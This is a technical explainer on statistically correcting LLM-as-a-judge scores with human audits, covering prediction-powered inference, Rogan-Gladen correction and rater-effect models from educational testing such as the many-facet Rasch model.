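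The slope is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error in the raw rate and in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. When J is 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the raw rate becomes 1.7 points. When J is 0.1, it becomes 10 points, and the corrected rate can easily fall below 0% or above 100%. When J is 0, no correction is possible because the verdicts contain no information about the pass rate.

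Even a fairly good judge may not be worth correcting this way. Suppose the audit set for the 90% and 70% judge has 50 good and 50 bad outputs, and the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. At a true pass rate of 50%, the corrected rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Having people grade 100 random outputs without using the judge would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which the corrected judge does better. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs needs an accuracy of at least 85%, and at 85% it does better only when the true pass rate is close to 50%. At 90%, it does better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. The paper estimated the accuracy of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None met the conditions, though Claude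 Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction did remove most of the bias when the paper used it to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The paper mentions needing about 200 labels for an interval under 10 points wide, but that is for a raw rate of 30%, which the judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 70% of bad ones would give a system whose outputs all deserve to fail. At a true rate of 50%, the paper's formula requires about 640 labels.

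### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity.

1. Run the judge on all the outputs and average its verdicts.
2. Have people grade a random sample of the same outputs.
3. Average the differences between the human and judge verdicts in that sample.
4. Add this average difference to the judge's overall average.

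Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 outputs. In a random audit set of 100, people pass 50 and the judge passes 60, so the average difference (human minus judge) is −10 percentage points and the corrected pass rate is 50%. The method also works for numerical scores. In the running example, adding the average difference of 5 to the judge's mean of 55 gives 60. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's mean error.

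A noisy judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human grades alone. The tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the audit set + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average in the audit set)

The bracketed term compares the judge's scores on the audited outputs with its scores on the others. If the others score lower, the audited outputs were probably better than usual by chance, so the estimate should come down. A weight of 1 gives essentially the untuned method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores.

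*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best weight for pass or fail verdicts. The weight is the slope of the line that predicts the human verdict from the judge's, multiplied by n ÷ (n + m), where m is the number of audited outputs and n is the number of unaudited ones. When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have, this weight is almost exactly the slope of the regression correction.

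In the running example that slope is 1, so tuning changes nothing. For the noisier judge, with a noise SD of 10, the slope is 0.4. With 100 human scores and unlimited scores from this judge, the standard error is 1.12 points for the human scores alone, 1.22 for the untuned method and 1.02 for the tuned one.

Regression is the right choice for an average in this case because the audited outputs come from the system being measured. The correction only has to predict how far that sample differs by chance from the rest of the outputs, and judge noise makes up the same proportion of this difference as it does of the differences between single scores.

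### Which method is more precise?

The next table compares the methods for the judge with 90% and 70% accuracy, given a true pass rate of 50%, 100 human labels and unlimited verdicts. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.5 | 60 |
| Human labels only | 5.0 | 100 |
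| Prediction-powered | 4.4 | 132 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 4.0 | 160 |

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the direct evidence that people passed about half of a random sample. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass or fail verdicts in large samples, the untuned prediction-powered method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be. Both results assume that the audit set is a random sample of the outputs being measured.

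They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. They used the human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons to correct each judge's verdicts on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

| Method | Average width of interval | Coverage |
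|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| Prediction-powered | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers at least three quarters of the possible range is nearly useless. These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six judge–opponent pairs.

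The test doesn't show that the judges saved any human work. Each audit set had 41 to 49 human votes, and those votes alone would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. The tuned method beat the other corrections, but using the human votes alone would probably have worked just as well.

When labels are very scarce, a slightly biased but steadier estimate can be preferable to an unbiased one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range derived from the audit set. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Applying the method separately to outputs where the judge was more confident and outputs where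 it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

### Borrowing an audit from another system

Prediction-powered inference loses its advantage when the audit set comes from a different system. Suppose the audited system had a true pass rate of 50%, and the developers reuse its audit for a new system with a true pass rate of 80%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 78%, of the new outputs.

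| Method with the old audit | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% |
| Prediction-powered | 68% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 61% |

This ranking of the methods is the reverse of their ranking by precision. The tuned method is the most precise partly because it relies heavily on the human pass rate in the audit set, and that rate is what has changed.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this on human preferences between pairs of answers. People preferred the first answer about 51% of the time in the test data, and the researchers varied that share in the audit set. Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the true share on average. The paper's own correction, which predicts the human preference from the judge's score, was 14 points too low when the share in the audit set was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%.

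*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these methods are closely related. A tuned prediction-powered estimate that borrows another system's audit is right on average only when its weight λ equals 1 ÷ J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Carrying a correction from one system to another therefore requires dividing by J, which magnifies errors when the judge is weak.

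### When two models share one correction

With Rogan–Gladen, developers can audit a judge once and reuse the result for every new model if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them. Fiedler tested that assumption on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Fiedler used the answer key as ground truth.

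Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points. The shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers only.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate | +14.9 | +13.7 |

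With the shared correction, the better model appears far behind. The 95% interval for Mistral Large runs from −49.3 to −19.4, so a developer could not tell from the result that the order is wrong.

The raw verdicts already had the models in the wrong order, because the judges were much better at recognising Qwen's correct reasoning than Gemma's. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. A shared correction can't repair this, because it subtracts the same constant from both pass rates and divides both by the same J, which can only stretch the raw gap. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so dividing by it stretches the raw gap from −12.7 points to about −33.

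Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided the confident mistake, but their intervals were about 100 points wide or more. The tuned prediction-powered method put the models in the right order but estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimates but narrowed the intervals, which then excluded the true gap. With judges this weak, the method relies mostly on the labelled answers, and Gemma probably happened to do unusually well on the third of the questions that were labelled.

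Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology this would have given a clear warning, since J for Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On maths questions the warning would have been much weaker, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. The models were almost exactly tied on those questions, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Checking J for each model also requires labels for each model, which adds back some of the labelling that a shared correction avoids.

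### Testing whether a correction still applies

*Causal Judge Evaluation* offers a more direct check. Its main experiment used about 5,000 user prompts and five systems, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the reference scores. Because the reference scores also came from an AI, the experiment can show whether the statistics work but not how well an AI judge can stand in for people.

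The researchers corrected the judge's scores with isotonic regression, averaged them over all outputs, and added the mean error that remained in the audit set. This is prediction-powered inference with a curve instead of a constant weight. The typical error in a system's average fell from 8.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

The 95% intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 repeated runs. The intervals measured only sampling error, which is tiny with thousands of outputs, while the judge's bias stayed the same size. The corrected intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time, but only because the researchers also refitted the curve on resampled data to account for the uncertainty in the correction. When they treated the curve as exact, coverage was between 15% and 52%. (These figures leave out one system that was built to break the correction.)

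To test whether the correction applies to a new system, an auditor collects reference scores for 50 to 200 of its outputs, corrects the judge's scores for those outputs with the old curve, and averages the remaining errors. If the average is clearly different from zero, the corrected scores are too high or too low on average, and the auditor should fit a new curve or stop reporting averages for that system.

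Three of the four new systems passed: a copy of the original model, a larger model, and the original model with a different system prompt. The fourth, which was instructed to give confusing and unhelpful answers, failed because its corrected scores were still 31 points too high on average, but it correctly ranked last.

This test would also detect the mistake at the start of this section. When developers apply the old regression correction to the new system, it gives a mean of 65 instead of 70. With 50 human scores, the average remaining error would be about +5 with a standard error of 1.2, which is very unlikely to be chance. Adding 5 points would correct the mean. The paper mentions this option but recommends a new correction, because adding a constant fixes only the mean.

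A system can pass even if the correction is wrong for many of its outputs, as long as the errors cancel out. The result also applies only to the system tested. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores for its own work were 6.5 points too high on average, so a correction that works for other models' outputs may fail when a judge grades itself.

### How many human labels a judge can save

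The number of human labels a judge saves depends on the correlation r between its scores and the human scores. With unlimited judge scores and the best linear weight, each human label is worth 1 ÷ (1 − r²) human labels used without a judge.

| Correlation | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.71 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The judge's bias doesn't appear in this formula, because the audit set removes it. A harsh judge that ranks outputs well can therefore save more labels than an unbiased judge that ranks them poorly.

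In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The judge also gets 900 right, and it marks the model's answers by comparing them with its own. Each of the judge's 100 wrong answers produces a wrong verdict, so there are as many wrong verdicts as there are wrong answers from the model.

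In the best case, all the judge's mistakes fall on questions the model got right, so the judge rejects 200 answers, of which only 100 are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. In the worst case, the judge and the model make the same mistakes, so the judge approves every answer and its verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

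The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. It doesn't apply when a strong judge grades a weaker model. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the limit allows.

Lyu and Thompson found almost no saving in human labels on the workplace tasks in O\*NET-Bench. They labelled only part of the test sample and used the judges to help estimate the workers' average rating and acceptance rate. With the simplest tuned method, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.96 to 1.02 times that with human labels alone, depending on the judge and the number of labels. A more elaborate method produced wider intervals than human labels alone at every number of labels tested.

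The judges predicted individual workers' ratings too poorly to do better. Even after correction, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in the ratings, so using it with 100 labels could give an estimate at most as precise as 109 labels alone would. Random differences between workers may be part of the reason, since no judge can predict them. If only half of the variance in single ratings reflected quality, even a perfect judge could make 100 labels at most as precise as 200.

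A corrected pass rate can be accurate even when the judge contributes nothing. Applying the pass mark to corrected scores left a large error in the acceptance rate. When Lyu and Thompson instead corrected each response's probability of acceptance and averaged those probabilities, the error fell to 0.1 percentage points or less. But a control that ignored the judges and gave every response the acceptance rate from the labelled data had a similarly small error, so the human labels alone were enough to estimate the overall rate accurately.

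## Rater-effect models from educational testing

All of these corrections rely on human labels, and a large labelling job usually needs several people, each of whom grades only part of the work. Testing organisations also divide essays and other open-ended answers among raters. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes a study for Florida's fifth-grade mathematics test, in which 38 raters scored 557 students' answers to 11 questions. Individual raters scored between 70 and 2,651 answers. A low mark in such a study may reflect a weak answer or a harsh rater, and the mark alone doesn't show which.

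Raters differ in severity even when there is little room for opinion. Eckes (2020) studied the listening section of a language test, where nine regular raters and one expert marked short answers from 200 people. The raters' severity differed significantly, though less than is usual for writing or speaking tests.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other mental traits, have built models that jointly estimate the quality of the work and the raters' habits. The same models can include AI judges. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), testing frameworks treat an automated rater as another rater, and its developers have to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness.

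### Four rater effects

| Rater effect | What the rater does | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores low in general | Negative directional bias |
| Centrality | Overuses the middle of the scale | One cause of compression |
| Inconsistency | Gives equally good work different scores | Judge noise |
| Halo | Lets one overall impression decide the scores on separate criteria | Judge noise that the criteria share |

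Directional bias and compression do not correspond exactly to rater severity and centrality. Directional bias is a difference from reference scores, while psychometricians usually measure a rater's severity relative to the other raters. Compression can come from guessing as well as from centrality.

Halo matters when a judge's scores on several criteria are averaged. Suppose the error on each of three criteria has an SD of 5. If the three errors are independent, their average has an SD of 2.9. If they are identical because a fluent style raises the scores for accuracy, clarity and relevance by the same amount, the average still has an SD of 5.

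*Rater misbehavior*, a guide from Winsteps, which publishes the main software for these models, distinguishes four things an organisation might want its raters to do: give identical scores, rank the work in the same order, be equally severe, or behave like independent experts. Each requires a different statistic, and raters who do well on one can do badly on another.

These models describe the scores that raters gave. They can estimate how noisy a judge is, but their formulas don't include the judge's stated uncertainty, such as a claim to be 90% sure. To check that claim, an auditor has to compare it with the model's noise estimate.

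### The many-facet Rasch model

The most widely used rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects a rating, such as the answer, the question or the rater. The model is

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = q − δ − s − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The left-hand side is therefore the log-odds of the higher score when the choice is between those two.
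- q is the quality of the answer, measured in log-odds units (called logits) instead of points.
- δ is the difficulty of the question or criterion.
- s is the rater's severity.
- τₖ is the threshold for score k, which shows how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k.

Suppose two raters score the same answer from 1 to 4. The answer has a quality of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the three thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Rater A has a severity of 0 and rater B a severity of 1.

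| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of 2 over 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds of 3 over 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Log-odds of 4 over 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of a 1 | 2% | 9% |
| Probability of a 2 | 18% | 41% |
| Probability of a 3 | 50% | 41% |
| Probability of a 4 | 30% | 9% |
| Average score | 3.09 | 2.50 |

To get the probabilities, we give the lowest score a weight of 1 and multiply by e (about 2.72) to the power of the log-odds at each step up. Rater B's weights are 1, 4.48, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 10.96, so the probability of a 3 is 4.48 ÷ 10.96, or 41%.

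The extra logit of severity lowers this answer's average score by 0.59 points. It would lower the average score of an excellent answer, with a quality of 4, by only 0.12 points, because both raters would nearly always give it the top score. Severity in this model therefore shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, but the resulting change in points depends on the answer's quality.

### Why raters need to score some of the same work

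If rater A's batch of answers averages 3.1 and rater B's averages 2.5, rater B may be harsher or may have received worse answers. If both raters score the same answer, its quality and difficulty are the same for both, so they cancel when we subtract one rater's log-odds from the other's. In the table, the log-odds differ by 1 at every step, which is the difference in severity between the raters.

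One shared answer is too few to compare two raters' severity because ratings are noisy. On a 100-point scale, if each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated difference in severity has a standard error of 7.1 points after one shared answer and 1.0 after 50. Two raters with no answers in common can be compared through a third who shares 50 answers with each, but the standard error rises to 1.4. If no chain of shared answers connects two groups of raters, the ratings alone can't separate differences in the groups' severity from differences in the quality of the answers they rated.

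Raters can also be compared by giving them random batches of answers, which have the same expected quality, but this is less efficient than having them score the same answers. If quality has an SD of 10 and each rater scores 50 different answers, the standard error is 2.2 points, more than twice as large as with 50 shared answers.

This problem is much easier to solve for AI judges than for people. Teams have to divide the work among human graders because their time is limited, but an AI judge can usually score every output cheaply, and a new version can rescore the outputs that an old version graded.

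Even when every rater scores every answer, the scores show only how severe raters are relative to one another. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every rater, q − s doesn't change, so the model predicts the same scores. Software usually handles this by setting the average severity to zero. If every rater is harsh, as most of Sunkavalli's essay judges seemed to be, the model's quality estimates will then be too low. Detecting this shared harshness requires an anchor, which is an output of known quality or a rater of known severity.

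### What a severity term leaves out

In the Rasch formula, one extra logit of quality raises the log-odds by one, whoever the rater is. Raters can differ in how harsh or lenient they are, but not in how strongly they respond to quality. The judge in the running example was 5 points too generous at a quality of 40 and 15 points too harsh at 80, so no single severity value can describe both errors.

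One extension gives each rater a discrimination, α, which multiplies the right-hand side:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = α × (q − δ − s − τₖ)

Another model gives each rater separate thresholds. Raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds that are far apart, so an answer's quality has to be very low or very high before they give it an extreme score. The next table compares the two models on the same four-point scale, for a weak answer (quality −2) and a strong one (quality 2).

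| Rater | Average for weak answer | Average for strong answer | SD of scores for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.46 | 3.54 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination of 0.5 | 1.71 | 3.29 | 0.79 |
| Thresholds twice as far apart | 1.85 | 3.15 | 0.56 |

Both unusual raters compress the difference between the two answers' scores. The rater with low discrimination does so because its ratings are noisier. The rater with wide thresholds is slightly less noisy than the ordinary rater, but gives the strong answer a 4 only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for the ordinary rater. Stretching the scores would work better for the rater with wide thresholds, because it would magnify less noise.

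*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines both extensions and adds others. In its model, a rater can favour a particular person's work on every criterion, which can represent halo, and a score can depend on the work the rater saw just before. The previous output might affect an AI judge's score when the judge grades several outputs in one prompt, but not when it grades each output in a fresh prompt.

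More flexible models need more ratings. On a seven-point scale, fitting separate thresholds for each of 15 raters means estimating 90 thresholds instead of 6 shared ones. If a rater has given a score only once or twice, the estimates of the thresholds next to it are very imprecise.

### The hierarchical rater model

Another problem with the many-facet Rasch model is that it treats every rating of an answer as new evidence about the student's ability, even though ten ratings of one answer provide much less evidence than ratings of ten answers.

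Suppose a system completes 10 tasks, and the quality of its work varies between tasks with an SD of 10. Ten raters score each output with a noise SD of 5. The standard error of the system's average quality is

√(100 ÷ 10 + 25 ÷ 100) = 3.2

An analyst who treated the 100 ratings as independent would underestimate the standard error as √(125 ÷ 100), or about 1.1. Adding raters cannot reduce the true standard error below 3.16, because the system has completed only 10 tasks.

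The hierarchical rater model avoids this by splitting the process into two stages. First, each answer has an ideal score, which a rater with no bias and perfect reliability would give. Then each rater produces a score that may differ from it. Patz and colleagues describe each rater by a bias and a variability. The probability of a score k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ideal score − bias)² ÷ (2 × variability²))

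If the ideal score is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, a rater with a bias of −1 and a variability of 0.5 gives scores centred on 3 − 1, or 2.

| Score | Distance from 2 | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.135 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.135 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 3 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

The weights add up to 1.271, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. This rater gives the answer a 2 about 79% of the time and the correct 3 only 11% of the time. With a variability of 1, the probability of a 2 would fall to 42%. The two parameters therefore distinguish a harsh but steady rater from an erratic one. (The signs differ between models: a harsh rater has a negative bias here but a positive severity in the Rasch model.)

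Patz and colleagues compared the models on simulated data in which three raters scored 500 students' answers to five questions. The true variance of the students' abilities was 4. The Rasch model estimated it at 3.32, with a 95% interval of 2.82 to 3.89, which excluded the true value. The hierarchical model estimated it at 4.25, with a wider interval of 3.12 to 5.40, which included the true value. The researchers had generated the data with the hierarchical model, so the comparison favoured that model.

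This version can't describe compression either, because a rater's bias is the same at every ideal score. A more general version gives each rater a table of probabilities with one row per ideal score, so it can describe a rater who is too generous to bad work and too harsh on good work. On a five-point scale, the table requires 20 numbers per rater instead of two.

### Correcting human labels

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that testing companies often employ large pools of trained, experienced raters, while AI developers often rely on smaller, less trained groups. A few unusual raters can therefore distort results more in AI evaluation than in educational testing.

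One study applied a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater to data that OpenAI released. Fifteen people scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. When at least two people scored the same summary, their agreement was modest, with quadratically weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50.

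The analysis measured centrality by how widely each rater's thresholds were spread. Rater 10 was both severe and unusually likely to score near the middle of the scale. Distinguishing severity from centrality helps in managing a rating team, because raters who score too low need different retraining from those who avoid extreme scores.

The rater-effect model also changed the ranking of the sources. The raw averages put T5 ahead of the other language models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked first, ahead of the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the language models, partly because harsher raters had scored some of them.

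That explanation is hard to reconcile with how the ratings were collected. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered the scores of all 19 sources together. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each source and don't describe putting the results on a common scale. Since the zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, some of the new ranking may reflect differences between the 19 zero points. They tried to include all the sources in one model but couldn't estimate it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The evidence about Rater 10 seems more reliable than the new ranking.

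### Safety ratings from people who disagree

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings from a deliberately diverse group of people, who read conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (2025), fitted a Rasch model to a random subset of this data, covering 5 raters and 100 conversations. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained misinformation.

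In this analysis, a more severe rater is less likely to report harm. The raters' severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a difference of 2.49. For the same conversation and question, the odds of moving one step towards "yes" were therefore about 12 times as high for the least severe rater as for the most severe. These five raters are too few to show how much severity varied across the full group of 123.

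The raters disagreed in a consistent way. Infit, a common fit statistic, compares the size of a rater's unexpected scores with what the model predicts, and a value of 1 means a perfect match. All five raters had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, yet pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Much of this disagreement came from steady differences in severity, a cause that an ordinary agreement statistic would not have identified.

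Fitting the model also revealed a fault in the questionnaire. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three options worked almost like two. Niu and colleagues suggest removing that option or defining it more clearly.

### AI judges as raters

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a different model, the graded response model, to test whether small changes to a prompt affect a judge. It gives the probability of reaching at least a certain score:

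P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (q − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which the rater has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. If the quality is 0.5 above βₖ, a rater with a discrimination of 2 gives a score of k or higher 73% of the time, and a rater with a discrimination of 1 does so 62% of the time.

The "raters" in this study were four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds. The team tested seven models and set two standards. The first capped the coefficient of variation, which measured how much the judge's use of the scale varied between versions, at 0.10. The second required a reliability of at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates reflected differences between outputs.

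No model met both standards on every task. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but not for coherence, where its variation was 0.29. On image tasks, all seven models had reliabilities of at least 0.80 but varied too much between versions. Better prompts sometimes helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a conversation sounded, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut its variation from 0.28 to 0.01.

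A judge can be highly reliable in this test and still be wrong. The model estimates quality from what a judge's scores have in common across the four versions of a prompt, so if a judge always overrates long answers, length counts as part of the estimated quality. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the judges with people in a second phase. They subtract the typical estimated quality of outputs with the lowest score from that of outputs with the highest score, and find that this gap is nearly always wider for judges than for people. They conclude that judges perceive quality differences more broadly.

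Centrality could produce the same result. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a grader ranks outputs perfectly. If the grader gives the top score to the best 2% of outputs, their median quality is 2.3 SDs above average. If the grader gives it to the best 40%, the median is only 0.8 SDs above average. A judge that seldom uses the ends of the scale will therefore show a wide gap, whether or not it detects larger differences than people do.

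In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and AI judges find the same outputs hard to grade. They used the 1,600 summaries from Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers, with ratings from eight people and 17 open-weight models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings. An output counts as hard to judge on a criterion if its ratings are far from the Rasch model's predictions, which account for the output's quality, the raters' severity and the criterion's difficulty.

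| People | AI judges | Correlation for quality | Correlation for judging difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | All 17 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All 8 | The 7 largest | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 3 experts | The 7 largest | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The rank correlations between the larger judges and the experts were fairly high for summary quality but close to zero for how hard each summary was to judge. Noise explains some of the low correlation for difficulty. Each human difficulty value averages the errors of only three or eight people, so the correlation would be well below 1 even if the same summaries were hard for both people and judges.

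The AI judges and people tended to find different criteria hard. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group of raters, AI or human, if its difficulty was above that group's median. For consistency, which means that a summary's claims match the source, 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The AI judges were all fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may have less trouble checking claims against a source.

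Dubois and colleagues offer a more general Bayesian regression that estimates the effects of the grader, the system and the task together. It can also include combinations of these effects, such as whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. One version uses partial pooling, with separate averages for people and AI judges, to show whether AI judges as a group score lower than people.

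The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below zero. When the researchers removed each grader's estimated shift and simulated new scores, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns the researchers built in but provide no evidence about how real judges behave. Like the Rasch model, the basic version shifts each grader's scores but does not allow for compression.

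### What to do when the model doesn't fit

Psychometricians disagree about what a poor fit between model and data means. In the Rasch tradition, the data should fit the model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured, not a reason to change the model.

The main argument for this view is that comparisons between outputs shouldn't depend on who graded them. Under the Rasch model, if one answer is 2 logits better than another, every rater's log-odds for the two answers differ by 2. With rater-specific discrimination, they might differ by 2 for one rater and by 1 for another. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* adds that raw scores contain all the information the model needs to estimate quality and severity, so no rater's scores count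 for more than another's. A model with separate discriminations gives more weight to raters who follow the consensus, so a careful expert in a hasty group could look like a poor rater and be given less weight.

Mignemi and colleagues reply that real raters may well differ in consistency, and Choi and colleagues reject the assumption of equal discrimination as too restrictive for AI judges. The evidence on AI judges supports both positions, since compression and noise vary a lot between judges. A model that assumes equal discrimination will give as much weight to a judge that mostly guesses as to a careful one.

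The better choice depends partly on timing. A poor fit found before the main grading starts is a good reason to rewrite the rubric or replace a judge. Once the ratings are in, a richer model may be the only way to use them well.

Comparing groups of raters directly can reveal a problem that a good overall fit hides. The human ratings in Cong and colleagues' study passed the usual checks, even though they combined experts and crowdworkers who seem to have applied different standards. With the same seven judges, dropping the crowdworkers raised the correlation for quality from 0.41 to 0.69. A richer model might have given the crowdworkers less weight, but it wouldn't have shown that they were judging something else.

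Some researchers object to the correction. *DICES Dataset* deliberately avoids calling differences between raters bias or assuming that they should be removed, because people can reasonably disagree about what is safe. On this view, adjusting for severity replaces a cautious person's opinion with one closer to the group's average. That is reasonable when a rater has misread the rubric, but much less so when the rubric asks for a personal judgment. A team that wants to preserve such differences can report how much the raters vary alongside the corrected average.

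### When all the judges make the same mistake

If ten judges each add 6 points to every long answer, a rater model fitted to their scores will overestimate the quality of those answers by 6 points. The model will still estimate the judges' relative severity correctly and may fit very well. A human rater who doesn't share the preference will look inconsistent. Adding more judges with the same preference only makes the wrong estimate more precise. As Niu and colleagues warn, raters can be highly consistent while sharing a bias.

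The usual response is to anchor the scale by fixing the quality of some outputs at values from trusted graders, then to estimate each judge's severity against those values. For example, Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models to rate social media comments for hate speech with ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. People had already rated about 50,000 comments with the same questions.

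A scale built only from the models' ratings ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92). It measured the models' severity only relative to one another, so it couldn't show whether they were stricter than people. When Sachdeva and Boudol anchored the comments and questions to the human scale, all nine models were more inclined than the median person to report hateful content.

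Even this result was an average over questions. The models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity would predict to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. On those three narrower questions, their thresholds were also out of order, so the five answer options didn't work as a steady progression. This problem did not show up in the agreement statistics. On the violence question, for example, the models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76.

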